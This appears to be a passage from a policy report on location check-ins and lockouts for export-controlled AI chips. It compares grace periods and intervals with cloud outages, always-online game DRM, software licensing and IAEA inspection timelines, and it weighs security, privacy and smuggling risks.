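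The closest recent parallel is the Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025. Google's systems check that each request comes from an authorised customer who is within quota. According to Google's incident report, a policy change containing blank fields spread worldwide within seconds and crashed the checking software. Customers' requests then failed even though the services behind them were mostly working. Google's engineers found the cause within minutes, but the largest affected region took nearly three hours to recover, partly because so many restarting tasks overloaded the system they depended on. A verifier could face a similar rush if thousands of locked chips requested new permissions at once.

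Google promised to redesign the checking software so that requests would still go through if a check failed. An alarm-only scheme already works that way. A lockout scheme can't, because an evader could defeat it by disconnecting the chip from the network to make the check fail. It can only delay the lockout long enough for the service to be repaired.

Consumer products have had similar failures. Expired certificates disabled Oculus Rift headsets in March 2018 and Logitech's mouse and keyboard software on Macs in January 2026. In March 2025, an expired certificate left Google's second-generation Chromecasts, which were about ten years old, unable to prove they were genuine, and Google took several days to begin distributing a fix. The Chromecast failure resembles a failure of attestation, because an AI chip also relies on a chain of certificates to prove its identity.

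These failures made the news, so we can't use them to estimate how often a well-run service would fail. But they suggest that repairs can take from a few hours to several days, even when the supplier is a large company whose customers are all complaining.

### Would check-ins make the chips less secure?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's main objection is that a location mechanism would give attackers something new to exploit. Manufacturers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, so a flaw could reveal where governments, armed forces and critical industries keep their hardware. Older chips might keep the flaw for years. The objection applies to alarm-only checks as well as lockouts.

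The Action Fund replies that the checks would use attestation features already in the chips, so they would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. That is a fair answer about hardware, but it doesn't cover software. Any added program that uses the network can have bugs, and the landmark servers and chip registry would also need protection. The registry may be the most attractive target because it might list a chip's exact site, whereas the Action Fund says pings would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles.

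On privacy, the Action Fund argues that Nvidia's customers already let the company collect power and temperature readings, which can reveal more than an approximate location. The comparison works for customers who chose to share those readings, but less well for those who refused and would now have to report some data.

Critics also compare the proposals to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read encrypted communications. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that mechanism the following year, and the project collapsed. The Action Fund points out that Clipper was built to give access to messages, whereas a location check gives no access to models or data. The comparison therefore fails as an argument about surveillance of content, but Clipper still shows that a mechanism built for the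 government can contain flaws its designers missed.

The most serious objection applies only to lockouts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an attacker who took over a shutdown mechanism could disable chips on a large scale, and that people could die if hospitals or safety systems relied on those chips and had no backup. With an alarm-only scheme, an attacker could still do harm by stealing location data or triggering false alarms, but the chips would keep running.

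Supporters answer that the Chip Security Act doesn't call for a shutdown mechanism. The Action Fund quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It calls this an explicit prohibition, which overstates the quoted words. Manufacturers could still choose to build a kill switch, and Congress could require one later.

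Some lawmakers want to go further than alarm-only checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the Senate bill would have the Commerce and Defense departments study ways to modify how illicitly acquired chips function. In 2025 Representative Foster was already planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from booting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that he will propose operating licences for advanced processors in 2027, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Customers who accept alarm-only checks today therefore have some reason to wonder whether stricter controls will follow.

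### Foreign suspicion and lost sales

China's government has treated location tracking and remote shutdown as a single threat. According to a news report quoted in Schneier (2025), *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, the country's cyber regulator met with Nvidia over "serious security issues" and claimed that US AI experts had revealed both capabilities in Nvidia's chips. The quoted statement doesn't name the experts or describe any evidence. Nvidia denies that its chips contain backdoors, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think location can be verified without compromising the chips or customers' confidentiality.

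The part of China's complaint about shutdown doesn't apply to a scheme that only raises alarms, but a suspicious government may not believe that this is all it does. Publishing the software, as Nvidia has done with its Fleet Intelligence agent, lets customers inspect part of the system but doesn't show what a future firmware update might do. Customers who install Nvidia's firmware have to trust the company on that point with or without check-ins.

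The direct loss of Chinese sales would now be small. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* cites an August 2026 statement by Nvidia that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. Most of the customers who could be lost are in other countries.

ITI predicts that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". It says allies already have unfounded doubts about the security and privacy of American technology. It also worries that the bill raises the possibility of checking what chips are computing, which would be far more intrusive than checking their location. ITI accepts that companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location, but it opposes a government mandate and would rather BIS got more money and staff.

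The Action Fund argues that verification would let American companies sell more chips, because without a way to track them, Washington has to choose between restricting exports to whole regions and tolerating smuggling. IAPS also hopes location checks could reduce the need for broad export bans.

Recent events only partly support this. Commerce's November licence requirements for Southeast Asia are the kind of broad measure that supporters hope to avoid. But according to The Standard, Chinese companies had been using data centres there to train models remotely, which location checks can't detect. Verification may persuade Washington to allow more sales where it worries about smuggling, but probably not where it worries about who rents the chips.

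Nvidia has also questioned whether the problem is large enough to justify new rules. Infobae reports that Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion of controlled products was "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has. The Action Fund cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. At that scale, the published cost of alarm-only checks is easy to justify even if they prevent only a small part of the smuggling. Preventing 1% of $5 billion in smuggling would stop $50 million worth of chips, four times the highest annual cost estimate for landmark servers.

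That comparison doesn't settle the case for lockouts, because their main harm to operators would come from failures that nobody has yet measured. The trade associations want regulators to validate location checks "at a global deployment scale" before making them compulsory. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because the associations also oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. The criticism is fair for alarm-only checks, since a false alarm during a trial would do an operator little harm. The associations have a stronger case for testing lockouts before requiring them, but an alarm-only trial could supply much of the evidence by showing how many lawfully used chips a lockout would have stopped.

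Nvidia's own requirement may begin to provide such a trial. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes it as covering "some" overseas AI cloud providers, a narrower group than other reports suggest. These providers' experience would be better evidence about missed check-ins than about lost sales, because a company that depends on Nvidia's chips may install the tool even if it dislikes it.

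## What always-online software licensing showed

Some software publishers have sold programs that need regular contact with the publisher's server to keep running, a technique called always-online digital rights management (DRM). The server checks whether the customer has paid rather than where the program is, but the check-in interval, grace period and lockout work much as they would for a chip. Between 2010 and 2013, three companies released games that needed a constant connection, and Microsoft announced a console that would need a daily one.

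### Games that needed a constant connection

In late January 2010 the French publisher Ubisoft announced that players of its new PC games would have to stay connected to its servers the whole time they played, even when playing alone, according to GameSpot's *PC Assassin's Creed II stumbles on Ubisoft DRM server snafu*. The games allowed effectively no grace period. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Ubisoft Scrapping Always-On DRM For PC Games* reports that if the connection dropped, the game stopped instantly and the player often lost progress.

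Attackers flooded Ubisoft's DRM servers with traffic on Sunday 7 March 2010. Ubisoft claimed in an apology, quoted in TechRadar's *Ubisoft apologises after DRM server fail*, that the disruption lasted seven hours and that 95% of players were unaffected. Martin (2010) reported the next morning, in *Ubisoft's DRM servers go down, games unplayable*, that the system had been down for about ten hours and that nobody could play. The two accounts may cover different hours, since Ubisoft confirmed on Monday that its servers were under attack again. TechRadar estimates that the attacks locked out thousands of paying customers.

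In September 2012 Stephanie Perotti, Ubisoft's worldwide director for online games, told Rock Paper Shotgun that the company had dropped its always-online requirement (*Ubisoft On DRM, Piracy And PC Games*, 2012). She said its PC games had needed only one online activation, at installation, since June 2011. Engadget doubted the date after checking its archives, but not the change of policy (*Ubisoft doing away with 'always-on' DRM*, 2012).

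Blizzard's Diablo III, released on 15 May 2012, also needed a constant connection. Its servers were overloaded soon after launch. They were running "relatively smoothly" about 32 hours later, according to the company's statement in VideoGamer's *Blizzard apologies for wonky Diablo 3 launch*. Problems lasted longer in South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Blizzard Must Refund South Korean Diablo 3 Players* reports that Blizzard had misjudged demand in Asia and added servers there in early June. PC Gamer's *Blizzard to issue refunds to South Korean gamers affected by Diablo 3* (2012) reports that South Korea's Fair Trade Commission raided the company's Seoul office after complaints, and that Blizzard offered some players refunds to comply with consumer law. Blizzard kept the online requirement.

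Electronic Arts (EA) had similar trouble with SimCity, a city-building game, in March 2013. Players waited 30 minutes or more to connect, and some lost hours of work because the game saved their cities on EA's servers. The Christian Science Monitor's *SimCity crumbles under online issues* reports that Amazon stopped selling the game two days after its release. Lucy Bradshaw, who ran EA's Maxis studio, admitted that far more people had logged on than the studio had expected. Maxis more than doubled its server capacity within 48 hours and offered players a free game, PC Gamer reported. Five days after the launch, the studio said it had cut crashes by 92%, according to DFC Intelligence's *SimCity Limps Out of Gate* (2013).

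SimCity could run briefly without a connection. A reporter for Kotaku Australia disconnected his computer and played for 19 minutes before the game made him quit, and a colleague got about 20. When he reconnected, his city synchronised with the server normally. Maxis had called an offline mode "not possible", as The Next Web noted when the studio announced one. EA's *Offline Play Is Here For SimCity* (2014) introduced it as a free update, a year after the launch.

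A one-week grace period would have let existing players keep playing during Ubisoft's outage and the worst of the other two outages, provided that the games also saved progress on the players' own machines. But it would not have helped people who had just bought a game and never checked in, who are nearly all players at a launch. A newly installed AI cluster that needed authorisation before it could start would have the same problem.

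### The Xbox One's 24-hour check-in

In early June 2013 Microsoft announced a longer interval for the Xbox One, a games console due later that year. According to Microsoft's *Xbox One*, owners would be able to play offline for up to 24 hours on their main console, or for one hour when playing their games on another. After that, games would stop until the console reconnected, though live television and films on disc would still work.

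Microsoft withdrew the rule on 19 June, before the console went on sale. Microsoft's *Your Feedback Matters* promised that after a one-time online set-up, owners could play games from discs without connecting again.

Microsoft would have used the daily check to learn whether an owner had sold a game or given it away. Without the check, someone could have installed a game from a disc, sold the disc and kept playing. Microsoft therefore replaced the online check with a physical one, requiring the disc to be in the console during play, as on the previous Xbox. An export verifier might similarly accept an audit instead of check-ins. Customers also lost the planned ways of sharing games without handing over a disc.

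The check-in never took effect, so the episode provides no evidence about outages. It does show that customers may reject a check they would normally pass, since Microsoft expected most of them to play online anyway. Gaudiosi (2013) attributes the reversal to fierce online criticism, but the critics also objected to limits on used games, so it is unclear how much of the anger was about the 24-hour check-in.

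### Licences that tolerate months of silence

Business software often allows much longer gaps. Large organisations commonly activate Windows through a Key Management Services (KMS) host, a computer on their own network that confirms each machine's licence. Each activation currently lasts 180 days, but the machine tries to renew it every seven days, according to Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning*. Microsoft's *KMS Activation Timing and Discovery for Volume Activation* adds that the machine tries again if a renewal fails, and that the 180 days restart once it succeeds.

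A machine that loses contact just after renewing has 25 scheduled renewal attempts left before its activation lapses. Even if it loses contact just before a renewal is due, it has 173 days left, so a host that fails for a week causes almost no harm. Even so, Microsoft recommends a second host for networks with more than 50 machines. O'Reilly's *Implementing KMS Activation*, from the Windows Vista era, explains that the long allowance suits computers that travel. At that time, a further 30-day grace period brought the total to 210 days.

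Microsoft gives up a lot of control in exchange. The machines renew with the customer's host, not Microsoft, and the host stores only its 50 most recent contacts, so in a company with 1,000 computers it could not list those that had stopped contacting it. Nvidia's virtual GPU licences have a similar gap, since a customer's disconnected licence server can run for years without contacting Nvidia.

Adobe's creative programs, such as Photoshop, contact the company directly and try to validate the licence every 30 days, according to Adobe's *Internet connectivity, offline grace period, and reminders*. Customers with annual plans then get a 99-day grace period, while those who pay month by month get 30 days. The programs don't slow down during this time. A reminder appears after the first 30 days, again 30 days later, and daily from day 99. After day 129, the customer can open the program offline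 one last time.

In the terms used for chips, Adobe's annual plan has a check-in interval (T) of 30 days and a grace period (G) of 99 days. A customer who goes offline can keep using the software for 129 days if it has just checked in, or 99 if the next check is about to happen. Adobe warns that the first interval on some subscriptions is as short as five days. It also warns that Mac users who have turned off a background program may be unable to open their software offline, so an honest customer can be locked out despite a long grace period.

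| Product | Longest silence allowed | What became of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ubisoft's PC games, 2010 | None | Replaced by one activation at installation |
| Diablo III, 2012 | None | Kept |
| SimCity, 2013 | About 20 minutes, in reporters' tests | Offline mode added after a year |
| Xbox One, as announced in 2013 | 24 hours | Withdrawn before launch |
| Adobe, monthly plan | 60 days | Current |
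| Adobe, annual plan | 129 days | Current |
| Windows, KMS activation | 180 days | Current |

Companies abandoned three of the four limits of a day or less, while the three limits of 60 days or more are still in use. Longer grace periods probably do reduce complaints, because most outages end long before a 99-day grace period does. But none of these companies has published a count of complaints, and the products differ in other ways. For example, an office worker with a Windows licence didn't choose it and may not know that it expires. Diablo III's survival also suggests that a company can keep a strict rule if customers want the product enough.

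### The effect on piracy and sales

Ubisoft is the only one of these companies known to have claimed that the requirement worked. In 2011 it said the constant connection had brought "a clear reduction in piracy". When Rock Paper Shotgun asked for the data a year later, Perotti called that "an unfortunate comment" and declined to publish any, citing confidentiality. The interviewer added that no publisher had ever released data showing such protection worked.

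Ubisoft's chief executive had put the piracy rate for its PC games at 93–95%. Graft (2012), in *Can Ubisoft shed its DRM bad guy image?*, infers that the company's protection must have been almost completely ineffective, but that doesn't follow. Perotti said the rate applied only to some popular games and varied by territory, and even a 95% rate doesn't show what would have happened without protection. If 100 people play a game and 95 of them haven't paid, stricter checks that persuaded just one of the 95 to buy it would lower the piracy rate only to 94%, but would raise sales by 20%, from five copies to six.

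The checks could also have reduced sales. PC games made up only 7% of Ubisoft's revenue in its last full financial year before the interview, so a 20% change in PC sales would have changed its total revenue by 1.4%. Chris Early, the company's vice-president of digital publishing, told Graft that he doubted every pirated copy was a lost sale, and acknowledged that the strict methods were "more inconvenient to our paying customers". DFC Intelligence claims that many frustrated customers sought out unauthorised versions of games they had already bought, but gives no figures.

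Blizzard sold more than 3.5 million copies of Diablo III in the first 24 hours, according to CBS News' *Diablo III breaks PC-game launch record*, and 6.3 million in the first week, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Diablo 3 shatters one-day PC sales records* (2012). The always-online requirement clearly didn't make the game unsaleable, but fans had waited 12 years for it, and nobody knows how many copies an offline version would have sold.

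These cases provide no reliable estimate of how always-online licensing affected piracy, or of how many sales publishers lost by annoying honest customers. They can't be used to predict how much check-ins would reduce chip smuggling.

### How far the comparison applies to chips

A program costs almost nothing to copy, so a single unprotected copy can supply everyone who wants one. Chips can't be copied that way, so a smuggler has to obtain each one separately, for perhaps $35,000, and move it across borders. Check-ins could therefore be useful against smuggling even if similar checks failed completely against piracy. A software flaw shared by every chip of one model would weaken this advantage, but smugglers would still have to buy the hardware.

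Verifiers also have a practical alternative to lockouts that game publishers lacked, because they can investigate when chips stop checking in. Unauthorised copying is generally unlawful, but finding one silent player among millions would have cost more than a $60 game, so publishers needed the program itself to stop. Evading export controls is a crime that prosecutors actively pursue, and a missing batch of chips can be worth millions of dollars, so an alert can justify a phone call or a visit.

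Most data centres have a permanent connection and technicians on duty. Microsoft's 180-day check-in interval for travelling laptops is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary cloud company could check in. It is more relevant to a cluster on a ship or at an isolated site.

A verifier has relatively few customers, so it can also avoid some of the publishers' mistakes. Blizzard and Maxis had to guess how many people would connect at launch, whereas a verifier with a chip registry knows how many chips it must serve and can spread out their renewals. It can warn operators about maintenance and agree on compensation in advance, while South Korean players had to go through a regulator for compensation. But each customer also has more influence. A cloud company that buys thousands of chips can lobby against a rule or look for another supplier.

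Buyers under contract may also accept checks that consumers would refuse. A lack of complaints from neoclouds about Fleet Intelligence wouldn't mean the checks were harmless, so a verifier would have to measure interruptions directly.

An outage under a chip lockout would hurt honest users, as it did with games, and the losses would be much larger. At $2 an hour per H100, a seven-hour interruption like the one Ubisoft acknowledged would cost the operator of a 10,000-chip cluster $140,000. Unlike SimCity's players, data-centre operators wouldn't lose their work, because they keep their own checkpoints.

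In the Ubisoft attack, outsiders locked out honest users by overloading an authorisation service. A service that authorised AI chips would probably attract more capable attackers than a video game did.

Repairs could also cause unexpected lapses. Rock Paper Shotgun reported that Anno 2070, a Ubisoft strategy game, could be activated only three times, and that changing a computer's graphics card used up one activation. Ubisoft first told the website that the system was working as intended, then raised the limit. Data centres replace parts all the time, so a chip's authorisation shouldn't depend on the rest of the machine staying the same.

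Windows and Adobe's programs both renew early, which would also protect lawful chips from most outages. Their time limits don't suit chips, because Adobe risks only a few months of subscription fees on a dishonest customer. If chips locked after Adobe's 129-day limit, an evader could get about 7% of a chip's five-year life, or complete a training run the size of GPT-4's with about 4,800 H100s. With the Xbox One's 24-hour limit, the same run would need more than 600,000. A short limit is therefore worth far more against a chip evader than against a software pirate, and a verifier would have good reason to accept more complaints to keep it.

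Chip buyers would also depend on the verifier for years. In April 2024 Ubisoft shut down the servers for The Crew, an online-only racing game, and customers could no longer play it. Ubisoft had released the game after promising to end always-on checks. A chip with a lockout would become useless if its licensing service closed, unless the verifier first issued a permanent authorisation. An owner could reasonably ask for a commitment that the service will outlast the hardware.

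Finally, the publishers could change their own rules. Both piracy and lost customers cost them money, so they had reason to look for a balance. Microsoft dropped its 24-hour limit within about two weeks. The incentives are different for chips, because Nvidia or a reseller has already been paid for a chip that someone later smuggles. Nvidia would have a commercial reason to choose a lenient interval. If the government chose the interval instead, Nvidia couldn't withdraw the rule when customers complained, and operators would have to wait for Commerce or Congress to act.

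## Setting the interval and the grace period by risk

A verifier has to choose the check-in interval T, the grace period G and the consequence of a lapse together, because leniency in one can cancel strictness in another. Suppose a regulator starts with a 30-day interval and a 14-day grace period, then cuts the interval to seven days but extends the grace period to 37 days to placate operators. The longest possible delay before any consequence is still 44 days, and the average delay rises from 29 days to 40.5, because an evader always gets the whole grace period but, on average, only half of the interval.

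A short interval also achieves little if it only triggers an alarm that nobody acts on.

It is therefore safer to start from the harm. Let W be the longest time that a missing chip may keep running, and F the time the verifier needs to recover the chip after an alert. The grace period has to be long enough for honest operators to repair most faults, and what remains is the interval:

T = W − F − G

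For a lockout, F is zero, so a 44-day limit and a 14-day grace period leave 30 days for T. If the same scheme only raised an alarm and recovering the chip took 30 days, nothing would be left for T, and if the chip were somewhere the verifier could never recover it, no interval would be short enough.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The formula doesn't supply W, but nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for choosing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time, the time needed to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The table combines conversion times from the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards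 Glossary* with detection goals from the 2001 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same elements in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same elements in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

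The goals apply to the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount someone might be able to make into a bomb. For plutonium, that is 8 kg.

The IAEA no longer applies one timetable everywhere. The 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary keeps the categories of material and the conversion times, but the entries on detection time and inspection goals no longer list the fixed periods of one month, three months and one year. The agency now writes a plan for each state that sets how often each activity takes place. It considers six factors, including the state's nuclear industry, its cooperation and the agency's past experience there. Where a state has no plan, the agency relies mainly on older criteria that use conversion times.

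Even the default allowed some diversions to succeed before the deadline. Someone who took plutonium metal just after an inspection might finish shaping it within ten days, about three weeks before the one-month deadline. The conversion times exclude transport and final assembly, which would add time, and are based on the cautious assumption that the diverter has already built and tested everything else.

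The 2001 edition also sets error rates. Inspectors plan their samples for a 90% chance of detection when they want high assurance and a 20% chance when low assurance is enough. They usually limit the chance of a false alarm to 5% in each statistical test.

That false-alarm rate would suit occasional tests of data centres but not daily ones. If a verifier tested 100 sites once a quarter, a 5% rate would produce 20 false alarms a year. Daily tests at the same rate would produce 1,825. Reducing that to 20 would require a rate of about 0.05%, and the simplest way to achieve it is to wait longer before treating silence as an alarm. A shorter interval therefore tends to require a longer grace period, unless outages become rarer.

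### A conversion time for chips

A diverted chip works as soon as someone plugs it in, so the closest equivalent to a conversion time is the time it takes to move the chip, which the IAEA leaves out of its estimates. The moving times estimated earlier, based on assumptions about commercial freight, were 2.5 to 10 days for a few servers by air and 19 to 62 days for a 4,000-chip cluster.

If the verifier is worried about a particular result, it can add the time needed to compute that result to the moving time. At 40% utilisation, 4,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips would need about 38 days to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training used, which gives a total of 57 to 100 days. A run as large as Grok 4's would take about two and a half years for the computing alone. But training methods keep improving. If matching GPT-4's performance now takes 60 times less computing, as Epoch AI's trend suggests,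 the chips could do it in less than a day, and the total would be little more than the moving time.

The answer therefore ranges from about three weeks to more than two years, depending on what counts as a significant quantity of computing, which nobody has agreed on. The chemistry of plutonium doesn't change, but any figure for computing would also need frequent revision.

The comparison has other limits. Diverted plutonium can't be made into a bomb until there is enough of it, but a smuggled chip is useful from its first day, so chips have no natural threshold. The IAEA also deals with lasting governments that have signed agreements, whereas a chip verifier may have to deal with a shell company that will no longer exist in a year.

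Chips are easier to control than plutonium in two respects. They can have a lockout, and they have individual keys. The keys help against two concealment methods the IAEA lists: borrowing material from another facility during an inspection, and substituting dummy fuel assemblies. An inspector can mistake borrowed plutonium for the missing material, but a borrowed chip can't sign with the missing chip's key.

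### The Validated End User timetable

BIS once required AI data centres in its Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme to report twice a year. In return, the programme, created in October 2024, let approved data centres receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each export. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the reports had to include current inventory, the dates items arrived and who received them.

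BIS's regulations, as they stood in May 2026, set the deadlines at 15 July for the first half of the year and 15 January for the second. Separate guidelines required a count of chips at each facility every 1 February and 1 August, including any that the operator had lost, moved or resold. Operators also had to report theft, loss or tampering during shipment within 30 days. Some applicants had to explain how they would verify that chips had stayed in the approved country. The regulations gave ping times to nearby secure servers as an example but set no interval for measuring them.

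With the inventory reports alone, a chip that left on 1 July would first have been missing from the report due on 15 January, 198 days later. The February and August counts would have cut the longest gap to about five and a half months. Either way, the verifier would have depended on the operator's honesty.

This timetable no longer appears to apply. In May 2025 the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that had revised the programme. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, explains that the rule remained legally in effect. BIS rescinded it through a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both list the Data Center VEU programme among the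 provisions removed.

There is some doubt about whether the programme was removed completely. It is older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so undoing only the 2025 revisions could have restored the original version. The two law firms' summaries suggest complete removal, but the BIS (2026) press release doesn't mention the programme. Avellar and Grunewald described the reports as a current duty, but they were writing before the change.

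The November rule requires more frequent reports for some shipments. It requires a licence for chips going to four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States. Katten says these recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report. The difference matters for detecting diversion because an exporter knows what it shipped but must rely on the recipient to know whether the chips are still there.

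### Three regimes compared

The table compares three possible regimes against three kinds of evader. The ratings are judgements, not test results, and the two-day grace period for daily checks is an assumption.

| Regime | Longest delay | Reseller that wants to keep buying | Smuggling network that never reconnects | State-backed operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily alarm-only checks, 2 days' grace | 3 days to an alarm | Strong, if suppliers act on alarms | Weak, because the chips keep working | Weak |
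| 30-day time lease, 14 days' grace | 44 days to a lockout | Strong, because resold chips soon stop | Strong, if the lockout is reliable | Moderate |
| Quarterly audits of air-gapped sites | About 3 months to an audit | Moderate | None, unless it declares a site | Moderate, if inspectors get in |

Quick detection would hurt a reseller that installs chips, secretly sells some of them and hopes to buy more, because its supplier could hold back the next order. Daily checks could expose the reseller before a small consignment had arrived. A time lease would lower the price informed buyers would pay. Quarterly audits would give the reseller more time to sell chips and invent explanations, although a company that trades in hardware would struggle to justify an air gap.

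Alarms are much less effective against a network that never reconnects, because the people responsible may be gone before anyone investigates, and auditors wouldn't know where to look. A time lease still works. A small consignment that takes five days to arrive can be used for at most 39 days, and a large cluster for even less. But this assumes that chips leave the factory locked or with a short initial lease. If they worked freely until their first check-in, a network that never checked in would avoid the lease.

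A state-backed operator can afford enough chips to finish a large training run before a lockout, and the officials who would have to investigate an alarm may be on its side. It might also defeat the lockout by extracting a chip's private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats well-resourced states as the main threat and warns that anyone who extracted this key could fake the chip's location. The operator could then pass the daily checks and, if renewals depended on check-ins, keep renewing the lease.

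The paper suggests physical inspections as a substitute where chips aren't secure enough. Inspections are harder to fool in this way, but three months between visits is enough time for many training runs, and a state can delay a visit. Choosing a random date in each quarter would make it harder for operators to prepare, but two audits could then be almost six months apart, if one fell at the start of a quarter and the next at the end of the following one.

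Daily checks and a time lease work better together. If a chip checks in every day and receives a new 44-day lease each time, the verifier can get an alarm after three days of silence, and the chip locks after 44. Daily renewal gives an honest operator at least 43 days to fix an outage, compared with as few as 14 under monthly renewal. A smuggler who takes the chip right after a renewal can use it for 44 days under either schedule. A thief who can't choose the moment gets about 43.5 days on average with daily renewal, instead of 29 with monthly renewal. For sites with an internet connection, that seems an acceptable tradeoff for far fewer wrongful lockouts, but the verifier should use only the alarm until someone has shown that the lockout is reliable.

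### Tiers by destination and cluster size

The November rule already distinguishes between destinations and data centre sizes. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule names five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS can designate others.

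Under the size threshold for remote access, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of computing power, to companies based in China or other restricted countries. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch. A location scheme could use similar categories to set shorter check-in intervals for large clusters in high-risk countries.

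Evaders could adapt to both kinds of tier. Stricter rules for some countries would give smugglers a reason to buy elsewhere. Taiwan, where prosecutors brought the case over 130 servers, is not one of the five countries. An operator could avoid stricter rules for large clusters by splitting 3,000 chips among five sites of 600. The November rule counts linked data centres together, but this works only if the verifier knows about the links. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that when the potential evader is a state, monitoring may have to include even relatively small data centres.

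There is little reason to vary the check-in interval for connected sites, since a daily check costs almost nothing. Tiers make more sense for the expensive parts of the scheme, such as visits and audit samples. With the IAEA's two levels of assurance, an auditor would need to check 45 chips for a 90% chance of detecting a 5% diversion, but only five for a 20% chance. The larger sample could be for new companies and the smaller one for operators with a long clean record. Basing the tiers on an operator's record and cooperation as well as its country would also follow the IAEA's current practice more closely than using a list of countries alone.

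### Staged responses

Avellar and Grunewald would follow up a suspicious result from a delay-based check with a video or on-site inspection. A verifier could set dates for these steps. It might send an automatic query at the first missed check-in, require an explanation by day 3 and request a video inspection by day 7. By day 14 it would send an inspector and ask suppliers to hold new orders. A lockout, if the scheme had one, would follow on day 44.

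The early steps are mild because the evidence is still weak at that point. The IAEA similarly lets inspectors try to resolve a discrepancy in a site's records before they conclude that material is missing, and it lists denial of access as a possible anomaly in its own right. FDD (2017) cautions that failing to meet an inspection goal is not in itself evidence of diversion, and the same should apply to a missed check-in.

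An evader who knows the stages can prepare an excuse for each one, and by the time an inspector arrives on day 14, a few servers could be running in another country. The verifier can limit this by counting every deadline from the last successful check-in and letting only a new check-in or an inspection restart the clock, not an explanation. After a flood or a long power cut, an honest operator would then need an inspection to avoid the lockout, so the verifier would need enough inspectors to visit in time.

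### Reserve licences and several servers

Operators could keep extra licences on site in case the verifier's service failed, but an evader could use them too, as with the stored licences in Petrie's design. One extra 14-day licence would raise the longest time a chip could run after a check-in from 44 days to 58, and cut the number of H100s needed for a GPT-4-sized training run from about 14,000 to 10,600.

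A local auditor could instead hold the reserves and release them after confirming that the chips were still there. This would remove most of the evader's gain, but the operator would depend on the auditor during an emergency. If the chips already renew daily for 44 days at a time, reserves add little, because the verifier would have to be offline for more than six weeks before anyone needed them.

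Several independent verification servers would protect against both breakdowns and compromise, but the verifier has to decide how many must agree. Suppose there are three servers, each with an independent 1% chance of being offline and a separate 1% chance of being under an attacker's control:

| Approvals needed | Chance that honest chips can't renew | Chance that an attacker can approve a false check-in |
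|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three is a sensible compromise on these invented figures.

The weakness is the assumption that the servers fail independently. Three servers that run the same software or use certificates with the same expiry date can all fail at once, as mobile networks in Britain and Japan did in 2018. So different organisations would have to run them, preferably with different software. Even then, all three would rely on the same key inside the chip, and an attacker who extracted it could answer every server's challenges from a computer near the registered site.
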